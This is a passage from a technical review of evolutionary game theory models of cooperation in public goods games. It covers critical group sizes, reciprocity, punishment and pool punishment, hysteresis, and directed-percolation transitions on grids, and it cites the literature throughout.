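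Members' belief that others will follow their example is usually wrong. If one member of a fully cooperating group of 40 stops contributing, the fraction contributing falls from 100% to 97.5%, still far above the f_crit of 0.5, and almost nobody reacts. The member nevertheless goes back to contributing at the next review, for fear of setting a bad example. The critical sizes of 10, 40 and 77 therefore depend on how much influence people think they have. *Beliefs and Cooperation* (Huberman and Glance, 1994) defends the assumption that people think this way, partly by citing experiments by Quattrone and Tversky, who found that many people treat their own decision to vote as a sign of what others will do.

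That second paper also covers other beliefs. Members with "opportunistic" expectations think that their example matters little when few contribute, and again when nearly everyone does, because a little free-riding will go unnoticed. Their expected influence is proportional to f(1 − f) instead of f. A critical size still exists, with a range below it that has two possible outcomes. But f(1 − f) never exceeds 1/4, and if it simply replaces f in the rule above, the largest cooperating group shrinks from 77 members to 21. With long delays in information, the more cooperative outcome also becomes unstable, and the level of cooperation oscillates or varies chaotically.

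### Reciprocity without a critical size

Game theorists usually start from actual responses instead of beliefs about influence. Under the grim trigger strategy, a player contributes until somebody defects and never contributes again after that. Let w be the probability that another round follows the present one. In a group where everybody uses the strategy, a contributor earns r − 1 in every round, which adds up to (r − 1)/(1 − w). A player who defects earns r(n − 1)/n once and nothing afterwards. Contributing is therefore at least as good if

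w ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1))

The right-hand side rises with group size towards a limit of 1/r. With r = 2.5, it is 0.20 for four members and 0.33 for ten, and it never exceeds 0.40. If the chance of another round is above 40%, cooperation is therefore stable in a group of any size. A horizon of 50 rounds corresponds to w = 0.98, far above this limit, yet members in Huberman and Glance's model stop cooperating in groups larger than 77. The results differ because under grim trigger a single defection makes everybody stop contributing at once, however large the group, whereas Huberman and Glance's members expect their choice to have less effect as the group grows.

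Grim trigger depends on perfect monitoring and execution. If each member accidentally fails to contribute with probability e in each round, and everyone notices, cooperation survives a round with probability (1 − e)^n. The condition must then hold with w(1 − e)^n in place of w. With r = 2.5 and w = 0.98, an error rate of 1% brings back a critical size of about 90 members, and an error rate of 5% lowers it to 19. More forgiving strategies would tolerate more errors but would also make free-riding easier.

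Larger groups are also harder to monitor. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, cite an experiment in which people tried to remember whether each of 15 group members had cooperated last time and were wrong 24% of the time. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations of reputation, ten randomly chosen members observed each interaction, and helping was stable in groups of 20 but rare in groups of 100. Powers and Lehmann argue that many theoretical models leave out this problem by assuming the same error rate at every group size.

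### Why reciprocators rarely get started

Even with perfect information, a strategy that can sustain cooperation may be unable to establish it. As Powers and Lehmann report, Boyd and Richerson showed this for large groups in 1988. They studied strategies of the form "help if at least a certain number of the others helped last time". In randomly formed groups, the only stable strategy of this kind requires all the others to have helped, because a more tolerant one lets a free-rider benefit while the rest of the group keeps cooperating. But the strict strategy is advantageous only in groups where every member uses it, and such groups are extremely rare when the strategy is rare.

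A short calculation shows how fast the problem grows. Let x be the fraction of strict reciprocators in a large well-mixed population, and let everybody else always defect. Groups stay together for T rounds on average. In the first round, a reciprocator is worse off by 1 − r/n. In later rounds, it gains r − 1 per round, but only if all its n − 1 co-players are reciprocators, which has probability x^(n−1). The payoff difference is therefore

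P_C − P_D = (r/n − 1) + (T − 1)(r − 1)x^(n−1)

and reciprocators spread only if their fraction is above

x* = [(1 − r/n)/((T − 1)(r − 1))]^(1/(n−1))

The table gives both conditions for r = 2.5, with groups that last 50 rounds in the final column.

| Group size n | Chance of another round needed for stability | Reciprocators needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 17% |
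| 10 | 0.33 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.37 | 79% |
| 40 | 0.38 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.39 | 96% |

The middle column hardly changes beyond ten members, while the last column approaches 100%. Full cooperation and full defection are both stable at every size in the table, as they were for goods with increasing returns, so a large group could in principle sustain reciprocity but would almost never develop it. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* simulates a wider family of reciprocal strategies in repeated public goods games and also finds that their success depends critically on group size.

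### Relatives and tolerant strategies

Reciprocators would find each other more often if groups contained relatives. Relatedness, R, is the chance that a rare strategy's co-player shares it through common descent. Boyd and Richerson had also considered relatedness, but they treated each co-player as a separate draw. The chance that all n − 1 co-players shared the strategy was then R^(n−1), which falls as n grows, so relatedness seemed to help little in large groups.

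Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, replied that relatives come in clusters. If one neighbour shares a gene with you by descent, your other neighbours are more likely to share it as well. In their model, people live in bands, and each band is a random sample from a larger ethnolinguistic group that exchanges a few migrants with other such groups. A rare strategy is then common in some of these groups and absent from most. With ℓ = 1/R − 1, a rare cooperator is the only one in its band with probability

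ℓ/(n − 1 + ℓ)

and the probability of k cooperators follows from that of k − 1 through multiplication by (n − k + 1)/(n − k + ℓ).

The next table uses these formulas, with r = 4 and a relatedness of 0.07, to show how many rounds a band must stay together for rare cooperators to spread. These cooperators contribute in the first round and keep contributing only if enough members, including themselves, contributed in the previous round.

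| Band size n | Contributors needed | Rounds needed, separate draws | Rounds needed, clustered relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 8 | 600,000 | 810 |
| 40 | 10 | 19,000 | 56 |
| 40 | 32 | more than 10²⁷ | 1 million |

Clustering helps most in practice with tolerant strategies in fairly large bands, where it reduces an impossible requirement to a modest one. Strategies that need most of the band to cooperate remain unattainable except in small bands that interact very often. Boyd and colleagues therefore accept half of the original conclusion, that reciprocity requiring a majority is unlikely to evolve in sizable groups.

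The other half depends on relatedness among foragers, which researchers dispute. Boyd and colleagues cite two genetic estimates, about 0.07 and about 0.01. At 0.01, tolerant cooperators can spread only if interactions last around 400 rounds in bands of ten and more than five million in bands of 40. As they spread, their tolerance means that defectors increasingly end up in bands that keep cooperating, and the population settles at a mixture. The strategies that can spread most easily end up with the fewest cooperators. Boyd and colleagues suggest that punishment, where a minority can push everyone else to contribute, better explains widespread cooperation.

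Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, condensed the result into one inequality. Let θ be the fraction of the group that must contribute for cooperation to continue. Rare cooperators spread if

T > (loss/gain) × [(1 − θ)^(−(1/R − 1)) − 1]

The loss is what a cooperator gives up in a round when almost nobody else contributes, and the gain is what it receives in a round when a fraction θ contributes. Competition between members of the same group reduces the gain and can eliminate it. In ten simulations, mostly with groups of about 80, the rule's estimate was within 30% of the number of rounds cooperators needed.

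With R = 0.07, the factor in square brackets is 18 for θ = 0.2 and about 10,000 for θ = 0.5. The factor does not depend directly on group size, so two large groups with the same relatedness and the same θ are equally easy to invade. But relatedness usually falls as groups grow. Boyd and colleagues use the approximation R = 1/(1 + 2nm) for a group of n people in which a fraction m are immigrants each generation. The exponent 1/R − 1 is then 2nm, so the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with group size. With 5% immigration and θ = 0.1, the factor is 7 for groups of 200, 193 for groups of 500 and about 38,000 for groups of 1,000. Groups beyond a few hundred members would hardly ever meet the condition, although the formula has no sharp critical size.

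### When larger groups help

Larger groups can make cooperation easier if players change partners every round. *Group size and cooperation among strangers* (Duffy and Xie, 2016) randomly divides a fixed population of Z players into new, anonymous groups of n each round. Players follow a "contagious" strategy, cooperating until a member of their group defects and defecting against everyone from then on. A single defection therefore spreads through the population until it harms the player who started it.

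Defection spreads much faster in large groups. With 12 players in pairs, a defection takes at least four rounds to reach everybody. In groups of six, it reaches five others immediately and almost always reaches the remaining six in the next round. Punishment arrives sooner, so a patient player has more reason not to defect. Duffy and Xie measure the temptation to defect as the extra payoff from defecting in one round, as a share of the payoff from full cooperation. For 12 players and w = 0.9, they calculate the largest temptation that the strategy can withstand. The last column gives the equivalent limit for a public goods game, which is the smallest multiplication factor that would work.

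| Group size n | Largest temptation | Smallest r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

When all 12 players form one group, the condition is the same as for grim trigger. The advantage of larger groups is substantial when measured by temptation but small when measured by r, because temptation grows with group size when r is fixed. The advantage also depends on patience, and at w = 0.5 cooperation is easiest to sustain in pairs. Pairs need an r of at least 1.75, compared with 2.13 for groups of six and 1.85 when everybody plays together.

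This effect is limited to small populations. Kandori showed in 1992 that when players interact in pairs, cooperation sustained by contagion becomes harder to maintain as the population grows, and impossible in the limit of an infinite population, because a defection takes too long to return to the player who started it. By contrast, *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* notes that in ordinary repeated games between two players, larger populations tend to make robust cooperation easier to evolve.

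Duffy and Xie tested their prediction in a laboratory with w = 0.75. Each participant played with 11 computer players and knew that they followed the contagious strategy. The predicted limit for stable cooperation was a temptation of 0.65 in groups of six and 0.40 in pairs. At a temptation of 0.5, which lies between these limits, participants cooperated in 80% of rounds in groups of six and 36% in pairs. At a temptation of 0.6, which is below the limit for groups of six but above the limit for groups of three, they cooperated 80% of the time in groups of six and 44% in groups of three. Each version of the experiment had between seven and twelve participants.

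The result shows that people respond to the threat of contagion, but it is weaker evidence about group size than it seems. Holding the temptation at 0.5 implies a multiplication factor, r, of 1.33 in pairs and 1.71 in groups of six. The smallest r that supports cooperation at w = 0.75 is almost the same for both sizes, at 1.43 in pairs and 1.41 in groups of six. Theory would therefore predict nearly the same behaviour at both sizes in a public goods game with the same r.

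Cooperation also depended on how many of the players were computers. When two of the 12 players were human, people in groups of six cooperated 42% of the time. When six were human, the rate fell to 6% in one session and 10% in another, although the theoretical condition for cooperation still held. People could no longer be sure that the others would start by cooperating, and in groups of six, one player with doubts was enough to set off the contagion.

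## Punishment, metastable states and hysteresis

A player who reciprocates can penalise a free-rider only by ceasing to contribute, which also hurts everyone else in the group, whereas a fine hurts only the free-rider. Hintze and Adami add fines to the standard public goods game and find that fines raise the critical group size but also make the outcome depend on how many players cooperate at the start.

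### How fines raise the critical group size

In their model, each punisher takes β/(n − 1) from every defector in the group and pays γ/(n − 1) to do so. A defector whose co-players all punish therefore loses β. Let ρ_P be the fraction of punishers in a large well-mixed population. A defector's average fine is then βρ_P, and the other payoffs are the same as in the standard game. For a cooperator who leaves the punishing to others, and so does not pay γ, the payoff difference is

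P_C − P_D = r/n − 1 + βρ_P

which is zero at the critical multiplication factor

r_c = n(1 − βρ_P)

Without punishers, this is the ordinary threshold, r = n. Solved for group size, the same condition is

n_c = r/(1 − βρ_P)

With r = 3 and β = 0.5, the critical size is 3 if nobody punishes, 4 if half the population does and 6 if everyone does. If everyone punishes and β = 0.9, it is 30. If the average fine reaches one unit, the cost of contributing, there is no critical size.

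These figures assume that the total fine on each defector does not grow with group size. Suppose instead that each punisher takes 0.05 from each defector, however many others punish. With r = 3 and everyone else punishing, contributing then earns more than defecting in groups of up to three, less in groups of four to 17, and more again in groups of 18 or more. Large groups would deter free-riders simply because they have more punishers, although each punisher might also have more defectors to punish.

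### Why the starting mix matters

Punishers are usually cooperators, so their number depends on x. Let q be the probability that a cooperator punishes, and suppose that defectors never do. Then ρ_P = qx. The average cooperator also pays γq(1 − x) for punishing, so the payoff difference becomes

r/n − 1 + q[βx − γ(1 − x)]

The expression in square brackets is positive when cooperators are common and negative when they are rare. Cooperators spread only if their fraction is above

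x* = (1 + γq − r/n)/[q(β + γ)]

The table gives this fraction for r = 3, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, with every cooperator punishing.

| Group size n | Cooperators needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 2 | any |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 6 | 100% |
| 7 or more | cooperation always fails |

In groups of four and five, punishment protects established cooperators, who would die out without it. It also protects established defectors. In groups of three, cooperators and defectors would do equally well without punishment, but with it, a few punishers among many defectors spend more on fining them than they gain, and the punishers disappear.

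In groups of five with γ = 0.2, rare punishers need r > 6 to spread, while the ordinary threshold is 5. This second kind of protection for defectors works only against cooperators who punish, because a rare cooperator who does not punish still needs r > 5. Defectors can hold out up to r = n(1 + γq), where n is the group size and q is how often the cooperators challenging them punish. For q = 0.3, this limit is 5.3.

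Between these limits, both full cooperation and full defection are stable in an infinite population. In a finite one they are metastable, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point until a large enough ice crystal forms, a process physicists call nucleation. Here the equivalent of the crystal is a chance increase in cooperators that takes their share past x*. Punishment then becomes effective and the rest of the population follows, whereas a smaller increase dies away.

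### Letting punishment evolve

Hintze and Adami tested this with 1,024 simulated agents in groups of five. Each agent has an inherited probability of cooperating and another of punishing, both starting at 0.5. In every update, the agents play with randomly chosen partners, and copies of other agents then replace 2% of the population. Agents with higher accumulated payoffs are more likely to be copied. Each copied probability has a 2% chance of mutating to a random value between 0 and 1. After 500,000 updates, or about 10,000 generations, Hintze and Adami picked an agent, traced its ancestors and averaged their probabilities from the point where the values had settled.

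With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, they found the following.

| Multiplication factor r | Probability of cooperating | Probability of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | almost 1 | 0.4 |

The critical r was about 4.15, compared with 5 without punishment. This fits the formula, which gives r_c = 5 × (1 − 0.16) = 4.2 for a punisher fraction of 0.2. The effect on group size is modest. At r = 4.15, groups of up to four would cooperate without punishment, and evolved punishment raises that limit to five. If everyone punished, the limit would be 20.

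Punishment stays rare because it is useful only near the threshold. Among defectors, punishing lowers a player's payoff. Once nearly everyone cooperates, there is hardly anyone to punish, so the probability of punishing drifts at random and averages about 0.5. The average never rose above that for any fine or cost that Hintze and Adami tried.

They also fixed the probability of punishing, p, at the same value for every agent. The critical r followed the predicted line, 5 − 4p, within the margin of error. For groups of nine they report 10 − 8p, although the formula gives 9 − 7.2p. The reported line is probably a slip, because Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods*, plot results for groups of nine and report exact agreement with the formula. When p is fixed, defectors punish as often as cooperators, so the cost of punishing cancels out and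 the starting mix no longer matters. These runs therefore confirm the shifted threshold but not the metastable states.

The cost of punishing also cancels in an exactly solvable version from *Thermodynamics of Evolutionary Games* (Adami and Hintze, 2017), where players stand in a line and play in groups of three with their two neighbours. A fine of 0.4 lowers the critical r from 3 to about 2.5 at the noise level they used. Adami and Hintze compare punishment to a magnetic field that makes neighbouring atoms line up, and suggest that this explains hysteresis. However, their formula gives only one level of cooperation for each value of r, so hysteresis does not follow from it.

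### The measured loop

Hintze and Adami looked for hysteresis directly by raising r slowly from a low value and then lowering it again. In the version that Adami, Schossau and Hintze report, with a mutation rate of 1%, cooperators became the majority at r ≈ 4.7 on the way up and lost that majority at r ≈ 4.2 on the way down. Between these values, the population's history determined whether most of its members cooperated.

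The loop is much narrower than it would be if every cooperator always punished, which would make full cooperation stable down to r = 1 and full defection stable up to r = 6. Even if cooperators punished half the time, the range would be 3 to 5.5. Two effects probably explain the difference. Cooperators who punish less do better as soon as defectors start to appear, so protection weakens when it is most needed. Mutation also keeps producing cooperators in a defecting population and defectors in a cooperating one, which makes both states easier to leave.

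The same loop would be hard to see if group size varied instead of r. If only the ratio r/n matters, as in the equations, then with r = 4.5 cooperation would collapse when groups grew from five members to six and return when they shrank to four. Only groups of five could sustain either cooperation or free-riding. With r = 45, groups of 48 to 53 members could sustain either.

The speed of the sweep may also account for some of the loop. Hintze and Adami saw slight hysteresis even without punishment, where the equations predict none. A population that changes slowly near the threshold will lag behind any change in r. Punishment made the loop much wider, so lag is unlikely to explain all of it. Repeating the sweep at several speeds and population sizes would separate the two effects, but Hintze and Adami report no such test.

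The population's starting strategy did not affect its long-run average strategy. Hintze and Adami expect cooperation and defection to alternate near the critical point. When cooperation is established, the tendency to punish drifts. If it drifts low enough, r_c rises above r and defectors take over. Punishment becomes worthwhile again once some cooperators reappear, and the cycle repeats.

Mutation also blurs the transition. Without punishment, cooperation rose more gradually with r at a mutation rate of 2% than at 1%. At 2%, the rise began well below r = 5, though cooperation still reached one half close to r = 5. Hintze and Adami compare mutations to impurities that smooth out a jump in a physical material.

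### Hysteresis without fines

Punishment and increasing returns both produce hysteresis because cooperators do better when there are more of them. Rao and Huang (2026), in *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games*, simulated players on a network who play in pairs and in groups of three. In a version with increasing returns, a trio's benefit grew with the square of the number of cooperators in it. When Rao and Huang raised and lowered r in steps of 0.02, cooperation followed clearly different paths, and the gap did not shrink when they increased the population from 500 to 800. Near the transition, most of 3,000 runs ended close to full defection or full cooperation. When the benefit grew with the square root instead, so that each extra cooperator added less, there was no visible hysteresis.

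The players in these trios were chosen at random. When Rao and Huang used trios in which each pair of players were also neighbours, the loop became much narrower and runs ended at almost any level of cooperation. Small clusters of cooperators survived more easily but spread less easily. A population's final state can therefore depend on its history even when more than two final states are possible.

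*Cooperation in changing environments* (2013), which studies two-player games on networks, reports that whether hysteresis appears depends heavily on how far the parameter moves before it turns back.

### Free-riding on the punishers

Punishment is itself a public good. Everyone benefits when fines discourage defectors, but only punishers pay to impose them. Economists call a cooperator who contributes to the pot but leaves the punishing to others a second-order free-rider. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* describes how this can undermine cooperation, because when punishing is costly, second-order free-riders end up better off than cooperators who punish.

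When defectors are rare, a cooperator gains little by not punishing them. With γ = 0.2 and 5% defectors, a cooperator who stops punishing saves 0.01 units per game, a hundredth of the cost of contributing. But in a large well-mixed population, nothing offsets this small disadvantage of punishing, so punishers gradually dwindle until the remaining fines are too small to stop defectors. In the simulations by Hintze and Adami, mutation kept bringing punishment back, which is why punishment moved the threshold only part of the way.

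Punishing second-order free-riders, who contribute but do not punish, would help, but it also lowers the punisher's payoff, so the same problem recurs at every further level. It is also hard to do when individuals impose the fines themselves, because if everyone contributes, nobody has any reason to punish, and a second-order free-rider looks exactly like a punisher.

Pool punishment avoids this problem. Punishers pay in advance into a fund that fines defectors, much as taxpayers fund a police force. People who have not paid are easy to identify even when no one defects, and the fund can fine them too. In large populations, paying is worthwhile if the fine for not paying exceeds the payment, regardless of group size.

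Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, simulated such a fund on a square grid, where players join groups of five with their neighbours. Punishers paid one unit into the fund, and second-order free-riders paid half the fine that defectors did, so the condition predicts a switch at a full fine of 2. With r = 4, second-order free-riders wiped out the punishers at a fine of 1.99, and the punishers wiped out second-order free-riders at 2.01. The two runs looked alike after 100 steps and took about 10,000 to diverge completely.

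Perc also tracked the fund's budget. The fund could stay in surplus with defectors on up to half of the grid, but never while second-order free-riders survived. This is partly because the fund in the model fines offenders everywhere, including places with no punishers, so paying into it brings no local advantage.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, gave people a choice between peer and pool punishment. Most chose pool punishment when it also applied to second-order free-riders, even though it cost them money when there were no defectors. Setting up a punishment fund may be harder than maintaining one. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, note that pool punishment rarely emerges in models with very large populations, even if people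 can opt out of the game. They find that a matching fund that rewards cooperation can lead a population of free-riders to pool punishment, after which the rewards disappear.

### Pool punishment on a grid

Punishers can also survive without fining second-order free-riders if players interact only with their neighbours. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues found that costly individual punishment loses in well-mixed populations but can spread on a grid (*Punish, but not too hard*, 2010). Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc mapped the outcome of pool punishment for many combinations of fine and cost (*Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, 2011). In their model, each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five and imitates neighbours under the Fermi rule with K = 0.5. In each group, a punisher pays a fixed cost, and a defector pays a fixed fine if at least one punisher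 is present.

The table shows what happens at r = 2 as the fine increases. "Cooperators" here are those who do not pay for punishment.

| Cost of punishing | Who survives, from low fines to high | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | defectors; defectors and punishers; punishers; all three | all continuous |
| 0.1 | defectors; defectors and punishers; all three | continuous, then discontinuous |
| above 0.212 | defectors; punishers; all three | both discontinuous |

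When punishing reduces a punisher's payoff only slightly, punishers first survive in compact clusters among the defectors, and their share grows smoothly with the fine. The continuous transitions that Szolnoki and colleagues checked have the exponents of directed percolation. When punishing reduces the payoff a lot, punishers and defectors cannot coexist, so one group replaces the other along their border. The border stops moving at the critical fine. At a slightly higher fine it reverses direction, and punishers eventually fill the whole grid.

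When all three strategies survive, they displace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Punishers take territory from defectors, defectors take it from cooperators, and cooperators take it from punishers because they avoid the cost of punishing. Raising the fine in this phase leaves fewer punishers, because the weakened defectors take less territory from cooperators, who then displace more punishers.

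With r = 3.5 and a punishment cost of 0.4, there is also a range of fines, ending at about 1.30, where the outcome depends on chance. The three strategies fluctuate more and more widely until one dies out. Punishers take over the grid if cooperators die out first, and defectors take over if punishers die out first. At r = 3.8, cooperators can survive alongside defectors without punishment. If the cost of punishing is low, a high enough fine replaces these cooperators with punishers in a single jump.

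Different starting points can lead to different outcomes without hysteresis. With r = 2, a cost of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, Szolnoki and colleagues started a grid 390 players wide from a random mixture, and punishers took over. When they started the same grid from large blocks of each strategy, all three strategies survived. They then placed the two outcomes side by side, and the three-strategy mixture invaded the punishers. On grids more than about 1,500 players wide, the random start also led to this mixture, because there was enough room for the more stable pattern to form.

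In a well-mixed population, nucleation requires a seed that makes up a certain fraction of the whole population, so it becomes less likely as the population grows. On a grid, a colony of a certain size is enough, and a larger grid has more places where one can form. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, saw this with individual punishers at r = 2, when punishing a defector cost 0.8 and the fine was between about 1.0 and 1.5. Grids less than 400 players wide usually ended in full defection, but punishers took over more often as the grid grew. A larger population therefore prolongs a metastable state if people mix freely, but can shorten it if they interact only with neighbours.

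A single non-punishing cooperator at the edge of a growing colony can reverse such a takeover if it has enough descendants along the border, and the grid then ends in full defection.

### Sanctions that do not reach everyone

A country can fine its own polluters but usually not those across the border, even though they share the same air. *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* (Bodnar and Salathé, 2012) studies this mismatch on a grid where players can share a public good over a longer distance than they can punish. It measures the reach of punishment by the coverage coefficient, the probability that two random players in the same game are close enough to punish each other. Players can also stay out of the game and take a fixed payoff.

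Limited coverage reduces the average fine proportionally, so β in Hintze and Adami's formula is multiplied by the coverage. With r = 3, β = 0.9 and everyone punishing, the critical group size changes with coverage as follows.

| Coverage | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30 |
| 90% | 15.8 |
| 80% | 10.7 |
| 50% | 5.5 |
| 0% | 3 |

Losing the first tenth of coverage nearly halves the critical size. Bodnar and Salathé likewise find that a small change in reach can determine whether a commons survives. If sanctions apply only to defectors, there is one threshold. Below it, the average fine is less than what a defector saves, and the population cycles through all the strategies. Above it, individual punishers dominate, although cooperators who do not punish still drift in occasionally and let defectors return.

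If pool punishers also fine everyone who does not pay into the fund, coverage has two thresholds. Punishment fails below the lower one, individual punishment dominates between the two, and pool punishment dominates above the higher one. Pool punishment needs more coverage because its members pay the full contribution even when most offenders are out of reach, while individual punishers pay only for the fines they impose. An international fund could therefore be the wrong choice for a problem it can police only in part.

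Bodnar and Salathé calculate how much time a population spends in each uniform state, assuming that new strategies appear so rarely that one takes over or dies out before the next arrives. The sharp transitions they find are therefore changes in which strategy prevails most of the time. A population where people try new strategies often would probably change more gradually.

*A well-timed switch from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* (2020) models parties in different regions that are willing to cut emissions. They start with local agreements and sanction those who do not join, then switch to global agreements once enough of the world has joined. This approach can greatly speed up cooperation because local sanctions can begin before there is enough support for a global agreement.

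## Continuous transitions when players have fixed neighbours

When players on a square grid keep the same four neighbours, cooperation in groups of five can survive at values of r below 5, the threshold in a well-mixed population. As r falls, cooperators first share the grid with defectors, then decline gradually to zero instead of disappearing in a single jump.

Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, measured this decline on grids 400 to 2,000 players wide. To speed up the simulations, they gave each player the payoff from only one group, containing the player and the four nearest neighbours. Players copied a random neighbour under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1, but decided as if switching would lower their payoff by 0.1 units.

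### How clusters protect cooperators

Under this payoff rule, a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours earns r(m + 1)/5 − 1, and a defector with m′ cooperating neighbours earns rm′/5. The table compares cooperators with the defectors next to them at r = 4.5.

| Cluster of cooperators | Cooperator earns | Defector touching one cooperator earns |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two side by side | 0.8 | 0.9 |
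| Block of four | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Straight edge of a large cluster | 2.6 | 0.9 |

A lone cooperator does badly, but each cooperator in a block of four earns almost twice as much as the defectors around the block. Those defectors therefore tend to copy the cooperators, and the block grows.

But growth makes the edge uneven. Suppose a defector on one side of the block becomes a cooperator. The defector in the corner beside the newcomer now touches two cooperators and earns 1.8, slightly more than the block member next to it. In general, a cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector if

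m + 1 − m′ > 5/r

For r between 2.5 and 5, this means the cooperator must have more cooperating neighbours than the defector has. Cooperators win along straight edges and lose at some corners, so their survival depends on the shapes of clusters.

This makes the threshold hard to calculate. Szabó and Hauert tried the pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours are both cooperators, both defectors or one of each, and estimates all larger patterns from those frequencies. It predicts that cooperators survive above r = 2.694, but in the simulations they survived only above r = 4.526. Szabó and Hauert attribute the gap to patterns involving more than two players. The corner defector probably explains much of the gap, because the approximation ignores that its two cooperating neighbours belong to the same small cluster.

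### Wandering colonies

Just above the threshold, the grid consists almost entirely of defectors, with a few isolated colonies of cooperators. A colony wanders because it gains members on one side while losing them on another. It can split in two, merge with another colony or die out. Szabó and Hauert point out that branching and annihilating random walkers, which are particles that move at random, multiply and disappear, behave the same way. Their transition between survival and extinction belongs to the directed percolation class.

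Directed percolation takes its name from water seeping down through porous rock. If a layer is completely dry, every layer below it stays dry. In the game, time corresponds to depth, and a grid that has lost its last cooperator never regains one by imitation.

Hauert's online tutorial *Public goods games* (2005) describes the same behaviour at the other end of the range, where cooperators displace the last defectors. The defectors survive in smaller, thread-like clusters that also wander, split and vanish. There is less evidence about the exponent here. In Hauert's simulations, the decline of cooperators looked like a power law, but the decline of defectors looked more like a straight line. Hauert suspects that the power law appears only very close to the threshold, where simulations take extremely long to settle.

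### How to measure the exponent

Szabó and Hauert report that just above the threshold the fraction of cooperators is proportional to

(r − r_C)^β

with r_C = 4.526 ± 0.001 and β = 0.55 ± 0.03. The accepted value for directed percolation in two dimensions is 0.584, about one standard error higher. Halving the distance from the threshold then reduces the number of cooperators by about a third, compared with a half if the exponent were 1, as it is in a well-mixed population with diminishing returns.

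To obtain such a figure, a researcher runs the simulation at several values of r, waits for x to settle and plots its logarithm against the logarithm of r − r_C. A power law gives a straight line whose slope is β. But the researcher also has to estimate r_C from the same data. Suppose the true exponent is 0.584 and the measurements lie between 0.01 and 0.1 above the threshold. Overestimating r_C by 0.003 would lower the estimated exponent to about 0.51, and underestimating it by the same amount would raise it to 0.65.

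Moving closer to the threshold reduces some errors but creates others, because the fluctuations in x and the distance over which players' strategies are correlated both grow without limit there. A small grid can then lose its last cooperators by chance even when a larger one would keep them. Hauert's rule of thumb is that the grid must be large enough that the number of cooperators typically fluctuates by much less than its average.

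A second method does not require the simulation to reach a steady state. The researcher places one cooperator among defectors at the critical point and records what happens to its descendants over many runs. Villegas and Meloni (2026) used this method in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, on triangular lattices up to 4,096 players wide, with about 460 million runs of a two-player game and 46 million of a three-player game. Each quantity they measured changes as a power of time, and the table gives the exponents.

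| Quantity | Two-player game | Three-player game | Directed percolation in two dimensions | Well-mixed theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the colony survives | −0.44 | −0.45 | −0.4505 | −1 |
| Average number of cooperators | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.2295 | 0 |
| Squared radius of surviving colonies | 1.135 | 1.134 | 1.1325 | 1 |

These measurements are much stronger evidence than a single value of β, because three quantities agree with directed percolation in both games. However, they do not come from the standard public goods game. Villegas and Meloni varied what a cooperator earns when all its co-players defect. In a well-mixed population, cooperators in their game survive once this payoff is above zero. On the lattice, the threshold depends on the details of the game, even though the exponents do not. The payoff had to exceed 0.038 in the two-player game and 0.262 in the three-player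 game, so having fixed neighbours made cooperation harder.

### Why different games share an exponent

Villegas and Meloni explain the agreement with an equation for the fraction of cooperators x in a small area of the lattice when cooperators are rare:

dx/dt = g₁x + g₂x² − g₃x³ + spread from neighbouring areas + noise

Here g₁ is the growth rate of cooperators when they are rare, and g₂ describes how other cooperators change that rate. The noise is proportional to √x, so it vanishes when there are no cooperators. Adding a third player to the game changes the coefficients but adds no new kind of term that matters near the transition. If g₂ is negative, cooperators hinder one another's spread and the transition is continuous. If g₂ is positive, they help one another, and the theory predicts a jump with two stable outcomes, as in the games with increasing returns. Villegas and Meloni confirmed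 the jump in simulations without a lattice but did not test it on a lattice.

In the standard game with random groups, g₁ = r/n − 1 and g₂ = −g₁. Both are zero at r = n, so no intermediate level of cooperation is stable, and the population jumps between full defection and full cooperation. That game does not meet the usual conditions for directed percolation, which include having only one stable absorbing state. If the rules favour neither strategy, the transition is instead the kind seen in the voter model, in which people copy neighbours at random.

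On the square grid, the condition does hold near r_C. A single defector among cooperators there earns 3.6 while its neighbours earn 2.6, so defection spreads and full cooperation is unstable. Full defection is then the only stable absorbing state.

### When players may abstain

Szabó and Hauert also let players stay out of the game. These "loners" receive a fixed payoff of 1, and the participants in a group divide the pot among themselves. If only one player in a group participates, that player also receives 1.

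This produces a cycle. Defectors do better than cooperators when many people contribute. Once contributions stop, defectors earn nothing and would do better to abstain. When most players abstain, two neighbouring cooperators can share a pot and earn r − 1 each, which is more than 1 if r is above 2. Abstaining works partly by making groups smaller. If three members of a group of five abstain, the marginal return rises from r/5 to r/2.

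| Range of r | Without loners | With loners |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 | only defectors | only loners |
| 2 to 4.526 | only defectors | all three strategies |
| 4.526 to 4.6005 | cooperators and defectors | all three strategies |
| just above 4.6005 | cooperators and defectors | cooperators and defectors |

Optional participation therefore lets cooperation persist over a wide range of r in which it would otherwise disappear. However, Perc and colleagues note that such a cycle leaves players on average no better off than if everybody abstained.

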